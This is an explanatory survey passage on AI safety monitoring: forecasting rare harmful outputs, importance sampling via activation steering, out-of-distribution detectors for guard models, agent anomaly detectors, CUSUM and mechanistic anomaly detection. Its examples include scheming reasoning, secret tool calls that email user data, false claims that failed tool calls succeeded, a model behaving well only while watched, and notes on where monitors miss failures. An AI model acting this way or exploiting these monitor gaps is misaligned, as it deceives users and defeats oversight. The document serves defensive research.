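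Choosing the Gumbel form sets ξ to zero, and this matters as much here as it does for rivers. With the same two measured levels, a ξ of 0.2 would raise the forecast for 100,000 queries from 2% to 12%, and a ξ of −0.2 would lower it to 0.6%. Jones and colleagues justify the Gumbel form by a loose analogy with how language models improve during training, and suggest that future work test how well each type of extreme value distribution fits.

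They forecast three quantities from these levels. The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among n queries. The behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold, such as 50%. The aggregate risk is the chance that at least one of n queries produces the behaviour when the model answers each once:

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

Aggregate risk can be high even if each query is very unlikely to elicit a dangerous answer. If 100,000 queries each have a one in 100,000 chance of eliciting one, the chance of at least one dangerous answer is 63%.

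In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) estimated how often a random prompt makes a particular token the model's most likely next one. Jones and colleagues later extended such forecasts to broader kinds of behaviour.

### How accurate the forecasts were

For their main tests, Jones and colleagues had a model write up to 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They split these into evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and separate "deployment" sets of 10,000 to 90,000. To save computing time, they mostly measured the probability of one fixed sentence containing harmful information, which they could compute directly from the model's token probabilities. This understates the risk, because a model can give the same information in many other ways.

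The baseline fits a bell curve to all the scores, which is equivalent to fitting a log-normal distribution to −log p. It extrapolates from typical queries instead of the most dangerous ones. The table gives the average absolute error in powers of ten.

| Quantity forecast | Fit to the ten highest scores | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
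| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 means a factor of about 50, and 2.4 means about 250. For worst-query risk, the tail method came within a factor of ten of the true value in 72% of cases. If that figure and the average error describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. The method is therefore often good but sometimes badly wrong, and a developer can't tell in advance which forecasts to trust.

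Separately, 86% of forecasts for 90,000 queries, made from 900 queries, were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, gives the 86% figure but not the 72%.

Underestimates are the more dangerous errors because they make a model look safer than it is. The tail method underestimated the worst-query risk in 34% of cases and the log-normal fit in 72%. Jones and colleagues treat a rate of 50% as unbiased, but a forecaster who knew Q_p(n) exactly would underestimate the worst query 63% of the time, for the same reason that a century has a 63% chance of at least one 100-year flood. The tail method's 34% therefore shows that its forecasts tend to be too high.

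The tail method was more accurate with more evaluation queries. In forecasts for 10,000 queries, its error fell from 2.2 powers of ten with 100 evaluation queries, no better than the log-normal fit, to 1.3 with 1,000. The method uses the ten highest scores, which are the top 1% of 1,000 queries but the top 10% of 100, too large a share to represent the tail well.

The researchers also tested behaviour that nobody was trying to provoke. They wrote 100,000 system prompts, the instructions a developer gives a model for a particular job, and asked a model multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. On single questions, the worst-case forecasts for the probability of the misaligned answer were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal fit. When the researchers averaged over groups of questions, the log-normal fit did about as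 well. A model's choice between two options may also be weak evidence of what it would do as an agent with real tools.

None of these tests extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of queries, but the flood table shows that long extrapolations can produce large errors. In a related experiment, their forecasts also overestimated more the further they extrapolated.

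### Measuring the risk of one query

All of this depends on estimates of p for individual queries. If p is 0.0001, a developer who samples 10,000 answers will see one dangerous answer on average, and will see none in 37% of attempts. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, needed fewer samples because they sampled from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and corrected for the difference.

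To make the unsafe version, they recorded activations on safe and unsafe examples, computed the difference between the two averages, and added a multiple of that difference to the model's activations while it wrote. This is known as activation steering. The steered model gives dangerous answers far more often than the original. To estimate how often the original gives them, the researchers multiplied each dangerous answer x by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the steered one:

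$$\hat p=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p_{\text{original}}(x_i)}{p_{\text{steered}}(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

Here k is the number of samples, and h is 1 if a separate judge model rates the answer as harmful and 0 otherwise. Statisticians call this method importance sampling. Suppose 100 of 500 steered answers are harmful, and each is 2,000 times as likely under the steered model as under the original. The sum is then 100/2,000, or 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives an estimate of 0.0001.

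The method works best when the steered model gives the same harmful answers as the original, only more often. Strong steering produces harmful answers more often, but they are less typical of the original model, and a few of them can dominate the sum. The researchers reduced this problem by mixing the two models' probabilities and by having the steered model write only the opening of an answer before the original took over. The resulting estimates matched those from brute-force sampling but required only a tenth to a twentieth as many samples.

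These measurements also show that checking one answer per question can miss most of the questions a model will sometimes answer harmfully. Angell and colleagues asked five models 313 harmful questions without any jailbreak. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, it answered 1.6% of the questions harmfully. After 10,000 samples per question, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of the questions.

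The method requires access to the model's internals, so outside testers usually can't use it on commercial systems. The judge's errors also limit how small a risk the method can measure. If the judge wrongly rates one harmless answer in 1,000 as harmful, the estimate can't fall much below 0.001, however many samples the developer takes. Estimating a probability of one in a million therefore requires a judge with a false positive rate well below one in a million, which is the same standard a detector has to meet.

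### When deployment differs from the evaluation

Jones and colleagues assume that deployment queries come from the same distribution as evaluation queries, which is the stationarity assumption again. They could not test this because they drew both sets of queries from the same pool. They acknowledge that attackers adapt to a model and that users find new applications for it.

Angell and colleagues had another model reword each harmful question 25 times without trying to make it more effective, and the estimated risk often changed by several powers of ten. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the most dangerous rewording raised Phi-4's estimated risk from about one in a million to 19%. If evaluators phrase their queries differently from real users, the two sets of queries may have very different tails.

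The same researchers also forecast the worst risk on unseen queries, and the forecasts were close. But they split the 7,725 reworded questions at random, with 30% for evaluation and 70% for deployment. The chance that all 25 versions of a given question landed in the deployment set is about one in 7,000, so the evaluation set almost certainly included some version of every question. The test therefore shows that the method can handle new wordings of familiar questions, but leaves open whether it can handle new questions.

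A small group of unfamiliar queries can make a forecast far too low. In the worked example, the forecast for the worst of 100,000 queries was 2%. Suppose that one deployment query in 10,000 uses a new jailbreak that works half the time. A sample of 1,000 queries from the same traffic has only about a 10% chance of including one, so the developer would probably make the same forecast as before. About ten of the 100,000 deployment queries would use the jailbreak, and the chance of at least one dangerous answer would be over 99%. Hydrologists have a similar problem on rivers where melting snow causes most floods but an occasional tropical storm causes the worst, because a curve fitted to the snowmelt floods can't be used to predict the storm floods.

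Queries are also less independent than yearly floods. Once a jailbreak works, its inventor may try hundreds of variations and post it online for others to use. The forecast might then be right about the average number of dangerous answers but wrong about their timing, since months with none could be followed by hundreds in a day.

Operators could test the assumption by committing to forecasts in advance, as earthquake forecasters do. An operator could fit the tail to January's queries, record a forecast for February, and compare it with elicitation probabilities measured on February's queries. It could also fit the tail to some customers' queries and forecast for other customers. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability during deployment and updating the forecast as new queries arrive. This would help with gradual change but not with a jailbreak that appears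 suddenly. Replaying real traffic in a simulated deployment could make evaluation queries more realistic, though a model that recognises the test may behave better than it would in real use.

Elicitation probabilities are even harder to measure for agents, because the whole task has to be run many times with the same files, tools and replies from other people. The published tests used single answers, apart from the multiple-choice questions, and Angell and colleagues leave agents and longer conversations to future work. An operator whose agents delete tables or send emails would first have to build a copy of the environment in which thousands of runs could do no harm.

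## Detecting unfamiliar failures in conversations and agent runs

A new kind of jailbreak can make a forecast of how often dangerous behaviour will occur unreliable, and can get past a guard model trained on older kinds. One proposed remedy is to add an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector, which flags conversations unlike the training data. The guard model and detector together might catch failures that the monitor's builders did not anticipate.

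### A test with held-out failures

This idea is hard to test on a commercial guard model, because its developer has already trained it on a huge range of safety data. A tester would have to invent several new kinds of failure, and the developer would probably add them to the next version's training data. Feng and colleagues instead trained their own monitors on deliberately narrow data, then tested them on well-known failures that the data left out. They named the benchmark Misalignment Out Of Distribution (MOOD).

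The guard models learned from 85,164 conversations. The researchers took prompts from a public collection, had an LLM answer them with varying degrees of harmful intent, and used a second LLM to judge how harmful each answer was. Four of the seven held-out test sets contain prompts unlike those in the training data:

- **Jailbreaks**, such as a harmful request written in a simple cipher.
- **Missing tools**, in which the assistant invents a tool or claims that a failed call succeeded.
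- **Hidden tool calls**, in which the assistant secretly does something else. In one example, a user asks whether 17 is a prime number, and the assistant also emails the user's data to someone.
- **Insecure code**, in which the assistant writes a program with a security hole.

The other three sets pair familiar prompts with unfamiliar answers:

- **Scheming**, in which the assistant's reasoning describes a harmful plan and how to avoid detection.
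- **Extreme sycophancy**, such as congratulating a user who claims to have murdered 13 people.
- **Controlling answers**, which steer the user towards actions that harm them.

The researchers had an LLM check a sample of the training data for each kind of failure. It flagged under 3% of the guard models' training conversations for six of the seven kinds and 7.8% for controlling answers, and the researchers attribute most matches to the checker's mistakes. However, the language models underlying the monitors were probably first trained on general text that described many of these failures. Feng and colleagues argue that this matters little because models learn what counts as unsafe mostly from later training. Still, a failure that nobody has written about might be harder to catch than these.

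### Combining the two scores

The combined monitor adds the two scores for a conversation x:

$$S(x)=S_{\text{guard}}(x)+\lambda\,S_{\text{OOD}}(x)$$

The weight λ is needed because Mahalanobis distances here are typically between 50 and 100, whereas the guard model's scores are much smaller. Suppose λ is 0.1 and the alarm threshold is 6. An ordinary harmless conversation with a guard score of −4 and a distance of 60 gets a total of 2. A jailbreak with an only slightly suspicious guard score of −1 and a distance of 90 gets 8, which triggers an alarm.

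The researchers chose the largest λ that did not lower recall on 784 unsafe conversations of the familiar kind. Choosing λ to maximise recall on the held-out failures would have defeated the purpose of the test. An operator could choose λ the same way, since this method requires examples only of failures the operator already knows.

The table shows recall for monitors built on Gemma 2 9B, a language model with nine billion parameters. Each monitor's threshold lets it flag 1% of familiar safe conversations, so a monitor that flagged conversations at random would have a recall of about 1%.

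| Test set | Guard model alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis distance | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
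| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling answers | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Average | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |

The averages include the familiar unsafe conversations, which the guard model already caught. Average recall over the seven held-out sets alone rises from 31.3% to 39.2%.

An operator could also catch more failures by lowering the guard model's threshold. At a false positive rate of 2%, the guard model alone has an average recall of 44.1%, nearly as high as that of the best combination at 1%. Adding the OOD detectors therefore gives about the same recall with half as many false alarms, as long as the harmless traffic resembles the training data.

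The benefit also shrinks as the threshold becomes stricter. Adding Mahalanobis distance raises average recall by about 12 percentage points at a false positive rate of 2%, but by only about 1 point at 0.5%. An operator with a base rate of one in a million needs a false positive rate far below 0.5%, and 2,160 safe conversations are too few to show whether any benefit would remain at that level.

Two other methods were less successful. Taking the highest score from five guard models gave an average recall of 37.1%, slightly below that of a single model, because the five made much the same mistakes. The other method used a general-purpose model to rate each conversation from 0 to 100 for compliance with a set of principles. Its average recall was 18.2% with Gemma 2 9B and zero with the five other models tested. This method sometimes gave safe conversations very low ratings. If more than 1% of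 safe conversations get the lowest rating, any threshold that flags failures will exceed the allowed false positive rate.

### Why some failures look normal

On missing tools and insecure code, the guard model did worse than random flagging, so it must have rated most of these failures as safer than the riskiest 1% of safe conversations. Perplexity does not help here because it averages over all tokens. In a sycophantic answer, much of the flattery is surprising, so the average rises. When an assistant lies about a failed tool call, only a few tokens are surprising, and the predictable tokens in rigidly formatted tool descriptions and calls outnumber them. This probably explains why adding perplexity lowered recall on hidden tool calls from 2.8% to 0.1%.

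Adding scores together can also weaken a warning, because one detector's low score can offset another's high score. Mahalanobis distance raised recall on hidden tool calls to 8.5%, but recall fell to 2.2% when perplexity was also included. An operator could instead set a separate, stricter threshold for each detector and raise an alarm if either is exceeded.

To understand the Mahalanobis results, Feng and colleagues plotted the activations of their largest guard model along the main directions of variation. Familiar conversations lay mostly along one line, running from safe to unsafe. Sycophantic and controlling answers also lay near this line, so Mahalanobis distance did little to help detect them. The tool and code failures lay further from it, and recall on those sets increased most in relative terms but stayed below 4%. The researchers suggest that the guard model had discarded distinctions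 that didn't matter in its training, just as the image classifier described earlier had not learned to tell dogs from cats.

That cannot be the whole explanation. When the researchers computed the distance from a model without safety training, which had no reason to discard those distinctions, recall on insecure code was 0.0% and average recall was at most 40.0%. The information may be present in such a model but hidden among many differences between conversations that are unrelated to safety.

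### Larger models and broader training data

Larger guard models caught more failures overall. In the Qwen2.5 family, average recall rose from 29.3% at 1.5 billion parameters to 36.0% at 32 billion. Adding both OOD detectors to the smallest model raised its recall to 36.7%, roughly matching the 32-billion model alone, which is about 20 times larger. But the smallest Gemma model with both detectors reached only 34.8%, well below the 40.4% of the largest Gemma model alone. Recall with both detectors also fell from 45.7% for the 9-billion Gemma model to 40.8% for the 27-billion one. Feng and colleagues suspect that they trained the largest Gemma model with unsuitable settings.

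Size did nothing for insecure code, on which all six guard models had a recall of 0.0%.

A developer could instead train the guard model on more kinds of failure. To test this, the researchers added some of the held-out sets to the training data and measured recall on the others. They wanted to know whether variety itself helps, or whether a new training set only helps with failures that resemble it. For each kind of failure, they therefore compared two results:

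1. The share of conversations flagged by at least one of six guard models, each trained with one of the other six failure sets.
2. The share flagged by a single guard model trained with all six.

With Gemma 2 9B, the single model did much better on scheming (82% against 58%) and hidden tool calls (41% against 24%). It did about as well or worse on the other sets, and caught only 1.9% of insecure code. Feng and colleagues conclude that variety helps with some failures but not reliably. But their comparison is somewhat unfair to the single model, because six monitors that may each flag 1% of safe conversations can together flag up to 6%.

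The same results suggest that training on more varied failures improved recall more than OOD detection did. Averaged over the seven held-out sets, the guard models trained on the other six kinds of failure had a recall of 51.8%, compared with 39.2% for the original guard model with both OOD detectors. Part of this gap arises because the two tool sets resemble each other. Without those two sets, the averages are 58% and 54%. An operator can use both methods, but these results give little reason to prefer an OOD detector to collecting more varied examples.

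### The cost of flagging the unfamiliar

OOD detectors can also raise many false alarms when harmless traffic changes. The guard model alone flagged none of the 500 harmless Swahili conversations. It flagged 10.9% when combined with perplexity and 98.4% when combined with Mahalanobis distance. If 1% of the operator's ten million runs were in Swahili, the Mahalanobis version would raise about 98,000 false alarms on those runs. Perplexity achieved most of the gain in recall with about a ninth as many of these false alarms.

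The researchers then added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the detector's reference data. The false positive rate on Swahili fell from 98.4% to 7.6%, while average recall stayed at 44.8%. The earlier formula for contaminated reference data shows how so few examples can have such a large effect. If 20 identical cases are among 85,164 reference conversations, no such case can have a Mahalanobis distance above about 65, and typical distances were 50 to 100. Real Swahili conversations are not identical, which may be why some false alarms remained.

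But the correction makes Swahili conversations look normal to the detector whether or not they are harmful. Before the correction, the detector flagged almost everything in Swahili, so it would probably have flagged harmful conversations too. Now the operator depends more on a guard model whose safety training was in other languages. Recall appeared unaffected because none of the seven failure sets was in Swahili, and the researchers did not test harmful Swahili conversations. An operator could test for missed harm by translating known unsafe conversations into Swahili and measuring how many the corrected monitor catches.

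Because of the same sensitivity, reviewers who wrongly mark a batch like OpenAI's 27 summaries as harmless could stop most alarms for that kind of incident.

### Detecting anomalies in agent runs

Researchers have also built detectors specifically for agents. In *Trajectory Guard*, Advani (2026) first represented each step of a run as a list of numbers, averaged the steps and applied standard anomaly detectors. Averaging discards the order of the steps. An isolation forest achieved an F1 score of 0.53 and a one-class SVM 0.55. Both did worse than flagging every run, which would have scored about 0.63 because nearly half the test runs were anomalous.

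Advani then trained an autoencoder on 5,752 normal runs. It reads the steps in order and compresses them into 128 numbers. A second part of the network converts the task description into 128 numbers. During training, the network minimises

$$L=\max\{0,\ \lVert u-v\rVert-\lVert u-v'\rVert+1\}+0.5\,E$$

Here u represents the task, v its run, v′ a run from another task, and E the error in rebuilding the steps. The first term places each run closer to its own task than to other tasks, and the second trains the network on how steps normally follow one another. The network should therefore detect both a sensible plan for the wrong task and a plan whose steps don't fit together.

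Its F1 score was 0.88 on customer-service plans and 0.94 on sequences of tool calls. It took about 32 milliseconds per run, compared with more than half a second for an LLM judge. Its precision and recall imply that it flagged about 5% of normal runs, and at that rate it would raise about half a million false alarms in the operator's archive. Its F1 score also fell from 0.96 on runs of two to five steps to 0.87 on runs of eleven or more.

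Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TrajAD*, used supervised learning instead. They started with successful runs in mathematics, reasoning, programming, web browsing and simulated physical tasks, and damaged them as follows:

1. Pick a step, usually in the middle of the run.
2. Insert an error, such as faulty reasoning, a pointless loop or a signal that the task is already finished.
3. Have an LLM write the rest of the run as if the agent had made that error.
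4. Label the run as anomalous and record the step where the error began.

This produced 31,742 anomalous runs, each paired with its original. Human reviewers checked 500 samples and agreed with the type of error in 96.2% of cases and its location in 94.5%.

The researchers then trained a model with four billion parameters to judge a run and name the first faulty step. Its F1 score, averaged over the two classes, was 81.8%, compared with 70.4% for the same model without this training. It also named the right step and roughly described the error 54% of the time, while no model without this training did so more than 9% of the time. Locating the error is useful because an agent can go back to that step instead of starting again. Leaving simulated physical tasks out of training barely changed detection on those tasks (83.1% against 83.8%), but the model located the error correctly only 38% of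 the time, down from 53%.

Even so, the trained model misjudged about one run in six. That may be good enough for deciding when an agent should retry a step, but not for finding ten incidents in ten million runs. Many of the agent errors, such as loops and redundant steps, are also wasteful rather than dangerous, and a run in which an agent efficiently stole a customer database would contain neither.

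### The trouble with manufactured anomalies

Both detectors were tested mostly on artificial anomalies. For *Trajectory Guard*, GPT-5 inserted one to three bad steps into normal runs, so anomalous runs also tended to be longer. For *TrajAD*, an LLM wrote the end of each anomalous run. A detector could do well by recognising extra length or the LLM's style instead of the error. The test on unfamiliar physical tasks doesn't rule this out, because the same procedure created those anomalies. A useful control would have the same LLM rewrite the ends of normal runs without introducing an error, then count how many of these runs the detector flags.

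Advani acknowledges the risk of circularity and tested the detector on two collections of failures from other sources, where its recall was 86% and 92%. But neither collection contained normal runs, so a detector that flagged everything would have achieved 100%. The runs came from different systems than the training data, and the detector may have flagged them for that reason alone. Advani also used artificial anomalies to choose the alarm threshold, so the method isn't entirely free of labels.

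### Adding up weak evidence

An agent that opens one customer record after another may never take a step that looks unusual on its own. The cumulative-sum method (CUSUM), which the statistician Ewan Page proposed in 1954, adds up small deviations over time. Let z_t be the unusualness score of step t, scaled so that ordinary steps have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The monitor updates a running total:

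$$S_t=\max\{0,\ S_{t-1}+z_t-k\},\qquad S_0=0$$

It raises an alarm when the total reaches a limit h. Subtracting the allowance k at every step keeps ordinary fluctuations from building up. The total can't fall below zero, so a long period of good behaviour can't offset later misbehaviour.

Suppose every step has a score of 1, and CUSUM uses an allowance of 0.5 and a limit of 4. Its total grows by 0.5 at each step and reaches the limit at step 8. A monitor that checks each step separately against a limit of 3 never raises an alarm. Averaging over the run would not help if the agent behaved normally at first. After 1,000 steps with a score of 0 and eight with a score of 1, the average is below 0.01, but CUSUM still raises an alarm at the eighth unusual step.

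The table shows when each monitor raises an alarm if every step has the same score.

| Score of every step | CUSUM | Single-step limit of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Never | Never |
| 0.6 | Step 40 | Never |
| 1 | Step 8 | Never |
| 2 | Step 3 | Never |
| 3.5 | Step 2 | Step 1 |

CUSUM catches a sudden large deviation more slowly than the single-step monitor, so an operator may want both. It also misses behaviour whose scores stay below the allowance. *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, from an online statistics textbook, recommends setting the allowance to half the shift the user wants to detect quickly. With an allowance of 0.5 and a limit of 5 in each direction, false alarms occur about once every 465 observations.

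That would be far too often for the operator, which has 500 million steps to monitor if each of its ten million runs has 50 steps. Assuming independent, normally distributed scores and watching only for increases, a limit of 14 would give one false alarm in about eight million steps, or about 65 in the whole archive. The run with scores of 1 would then trigger an alarm at step 28 instead of step 8. The longer delay is worth accepting because it grows in proportion to the limit, while false alarms become exponentially rarer. If scores fluctuated randomly around 1, a single-step monitor with the same false alarm rate would catch such a run within 28 steps only about one time in 2,000.

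Real scores are rarely independent, because an agent that has just done something unusual often does something similar next. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) therefore suggests looking for changes in how each score depends on the previous ones. Ignoring this dependence usually causes more false alarms than the calculation predicts, so an operator should set the limit using complete harmless runs.

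CUSUM is provably optimal in a particular sense when the user knows how scores behave before and after the change. *Many Steps into One* (2026) notes that if the user's assumptions about the scores are wrong, the delay before a real alarm can exceed the usual time between false alarms. For example, an agent stuck in a loop becomes more predictable, so its perplexity falls. A monitor that looks only for rising perplexity would be less likely to raise an alarm in this case than during normal behaviour. Keeping a second running total for unusually low scores solves that particular problem.

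### CUSUM on prompts and agents

CUSUM can also detect a change within a single prompt. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (Alshaalan and Rodrigues, 2026) studies jailbreaks in which an algorithm appends text to a harmful request. Some of these algorithms write fluent text, so its perplexity looks normal. The paper scores each token by the model's uncertainty about what comes next, relative to its uncertainty on the developer's fixed instructions.

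The researchers tested 1,012 attacks and 1,012 harmless prompts chosen to have similar perplexity. On one Llama model, average perplexity had an AUROC of 0.46, while CUSUM reached 0.88. CUSUM's alarms fell inside the added text 79.6% of the time. However, the main tests used an allowance of zero, so the total does not tend to fall during harmless text, and long harmless prompts will tend to reach higher totals than short ones. The researchers also chose the limit to maximise the F1 score when half the prompts are attacks, a mix very different from an operator's traffic.

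In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) applied CUSUM to 2,823 agent runs, mostly by small models. Dubey trained a simple network on healthy runs to predict the next step's features and used its prediction error as the score. The monitor kept separate running totals for the text, the model's uncertainty and the agent's actions, and used the highest, so that normal behaviour in one could not hide a change in another.

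CUSUM's advantage over a Mahalanobis detector with no memory of earlier steps grew with the number of steps left in the run after the failure began. In Dubey's test on 1,002 runs with deliberately introduced failures, CUSUM's detection rate was 9 percentage points higher when at most three steps remained and 40 points higher when at least nine remained. But many failures end too soon for this to help. In an outside collection of agent runs, 61% of failures ended within three steps of their start. With a threshold meant to flag 5% of healthy runs, the monitor caught only 4.8% of those failures, about what flagging 5% of runs at random would catch.

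It can fail even on long runs. Dubey found that every monitor based on surprise at individual steps missed slow drift away from the original goal. When each step closely resembles the one before, its score may never exceed the allowance, even if the hundredth step has nothing to do with the user's request. Comparing each step with the original request might reveal such drift, but the nearest measure Dubey tried, a check of the run's consistency with itself, detected it only weakly.

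The monitor also did poorly on failures that nobody had planted. Of 30 runs with more random outputs than usual, 11 failed on their own. The monitor ranked these failures no better than chance, and even after recalibration for the extra randomness it raised false alarms on 36% of healthy runs. Eleven failures are too few for a precise estimate, but the contrast with the planted failures suggests that results on artificial anomalies can be very misleading. Changing the underlying model also hurt performance. A monitor calibrated on a Qwen model had an AUROC of 0.53 on a Llama model doing the same tasks and flagged 75% of the Llama model's healthy runs. Recalibrating on healthy Llama runs raised the AUROC to 0.89. An operator would therefore need a new set of trusted runs whenever the model changes substantially.

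Simple rules did better on failures that Dubey already understood. Seven of the 11 unplanned failures were runs that stopped without an answer, and a check for an empty or unfinished final step caught all seven without a false alarm. For tasks that required adding up figures, one program recalculated the total from the tool results, and another confirmed that the agent had made every necessary call. On 120 new runs, these two checks together caught 93% of failures and raised no false alarms on 64 successful runs, which is consistent with a false positive rate of up to about 4.6%. Almost every monitor in MOOD missed cases where an assistant claimed success after a tool returned an error, and a similar rule could compare the claim with the error message. But somebody has to know about a failure before writing a rule for it. A rule that compares claims with tool results would not detect an agent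 that deletes something without being asked and truthfully reports that the deletion succeeded.

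## Detecting unusual internal processing in a model

Checks on an agent's claims and tool calls can't catch a model that produces the output its operator wanted, but for the wrong reason. Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center posed this problem in 2022. The center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a diamond in a vault, several cameras, and a model that predicts very accurately what the cameras will show over the next hour. (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to reveal what it knows.) The model usually predicts images of the diamond because the diamond will still be in the vault. But it will predict the same images if a thief is going to tamper with the cameras. People who see only the predictions can't tell these cases apart, although the model's internal processing probably differs between them.

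Mechanistic anomaly detection flags cases in which a model produces its output through unusual internal processing, even if the input and output look normal. For example, the detector should flag an ordinary request in English if the model handles it by a mechanism that it never used on trusted data. It should not flag a harmless question in Swahili, which is an unusual input for many services, if the model handles it in the usual way.

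Christiano hopes this would also expose a model that behaves well in training only because it has worked out that it must. In his example, a model always selects the output it expects to lead to the most paperclips. During training, it predicts videos accurately to survive. Once deployed, it gives false answers to help start a robot rebellion. A detector might notice that the model's answers now depend on its strategy instead of its beliefs about the videos. But one could also describe the model as acting for the same reason throughout, since it always chose whatever best served its goal. Whether a detector raises an alarm would then depend on how narrowly its builder defines a reason.

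### ARC's proposal

ARC proposes to explain a model's normal behaviour and flag whatever the explanation doesn't cover:

1. Collect trusted cases in which the diamond appears on camera and really is in the vault.
2. Find an explanation, in terms of the model's weights and the kind of input it receives, of why it predicts images of the diamond in these cases.
3. For each new case, test whether the same explanation accounts for the prediction.

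For example, the explanation might be that the images stay the same because light keeps reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms. If a thief swaps the diamond for a perfect fake between two video frames, the images still stay the same, but the explanation no longer applies. To explain how a complex model's weights produce its behaviour, ARC is looking for what it calls heuristic arguments, which people can revise when they learn more. These are weaker than mathematical proofs, which ARC doesn't expect to find for complex models.

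A real model will have many reasons for the same behaviour, and a few of the trusted cases may involve tampering that nobody noticed. In the simplest version, N separate reasons account for shares p₁ to p_N of the cases, and the builder assumes that the bad ones make up at most a share ε of the total. Any set S of reasons that covers almost everything could then be the complete set of good ones:

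$$\sum_{k\in S}p_k\ \ge\ (1-\varepsilon)\sum_{k=1}^{N}p_k$$

The detector flags a new case if any such set fails to explain it.

Suppose the diamond stays on camera in 95% of the trusted cases because nobody tries to steal it, in 4.99% because guards stop a thief, and in 0.01% because of tampering. The builder sets ε to 0.1%, so a set must cover at least 99.9% of the trusted cases. A set without tampering covers 99.99%, so the detector flags tampering. A set without the guards covers only 95.01%, so the detector accepts cases in which guards stop a thief. If the guards had stopped a thief in only 0.05% of the trusted cases, a set without them would have covered 99.95%, and the detector would have flagged their successes too.

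The detector therefore flags every case that depends on a mechanism rarer than ε. At the operator's base rate, ε has to be at least one in a million. If 1% of harmless runs each depend on some mechanism rarer than that, the detector will raise about 100,000 false alarms in the operator's archive. ARC expects these false alarms to be mild and manageable. That may be true for a vault, but it is less obvious for a system with millions of users.

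ARC is more concerned about good behaviour that is entirely new. If nobody tried to steal the diamond in any trusted case, the detector may flag a clever defence against a thief just as it would flag tampering. ARC suggests adding another sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. When the diamond is safe, for whatever reason, its safety explains both the camera images and the plate reading, and why they agree. When a thief fakes both, an explanation of normal behaviour can account for each reading separately but not for their agreement. A detector could look for this unexplained agreement instead of flagging everything new. In 2022, ARC had mostly put the idea aside until it had a working definition of an explanation.

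### Facts that an explanation takes for granted

One objection is that any explanation of a language model will contain facts that it doesn't explain. For example, a model predicts "Obama" after "Barack" only because the two words occur together in its training data, so an explanation has to take such regularities as given. But if it can take any regularity as given, it can assume that the model behaves well when people ask it to. That assumption fits the trusted data perfectly even if the model behaves well only while people are watching, and it leaves the reason for the good behaviour unexplained.

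The problem is worse for agents, because their success also depends on search engines, calculators and other people. If an agent hires someone, the explanation that this person carried out the agent's instructions applies equally well whether they guard the diamond or tamper with the cameras.

A possible answer is to assume only simple facts about the data and explain everything the network computes from them. The claim "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so a strong preference for simple facts would rule it out. This seems reasonable in principle, but nobody can yet do this for large models. ARC saw a good chance that finding the necessary explanations would be impossible.

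### Quirky models

A less ambitious version of the idea is to skip the explanation and measure whether the model's internal state differs from its state on trusted cases. To test this, researchers need a model that gives similar answers by two different methods. The AI research group EleutherAI built such models for *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (December 2023).

The models were trained to answer accurately when a question mentioned Alice and to follow a fixed but unreliable rule when it mentioned Bob. When adding two numbers, for example, Bob adds one to the first digit of the sum, so he believes that 12 + 14 is 36, while Alice knows that it is 26. Both reject the claim that 12 + 14 is 50, so the model's answer to that question doesn't show which method it used.

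EleutherAI fitted its detectors only on easy questions with Alice's name, then tested them on hard questions with either name. A useful detector has to flag the change in method but not the change in difficulty. The first detector used small probes at each layer, trained to predict the model's answers to Alice's easy questions, and flagged unusual combinations of their predictions. EleutherAI reports an average AUROC of 0.95 across all the datasets, and close to 0.99 on those where the models had learned Bob's rule well.

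However, a detector could get a perfect score on this test by checking for the name Alice, because all the trusted questions mentioned her and any question that didn't was unusual. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) describes a harder version with 16 names for characters who answer like Alice and 16 for characters who answer like Bob. The trusted questions used only four of the Alice-like names. The test questions used the other twelve and twelve Bob-like names, so every name in the test was new to the detector. On Mistral 7B, a seven-billion-parameter language model, a Mahalanobis detector did no better on this version than on the original for all datasets but one, and it often did much worse.

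### Features, scores and batches

The researchers tried several kinds of features. The simplest were the activations at various layers. Others, called attribution features, were estimates of how much the model's preference for "yes" over "no" would change if they replaced one component's output with its average. The researchers hoped these would show which parts of the network an answer depended on. They also used a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. One score counted the active features that had never been active on trusted questions.

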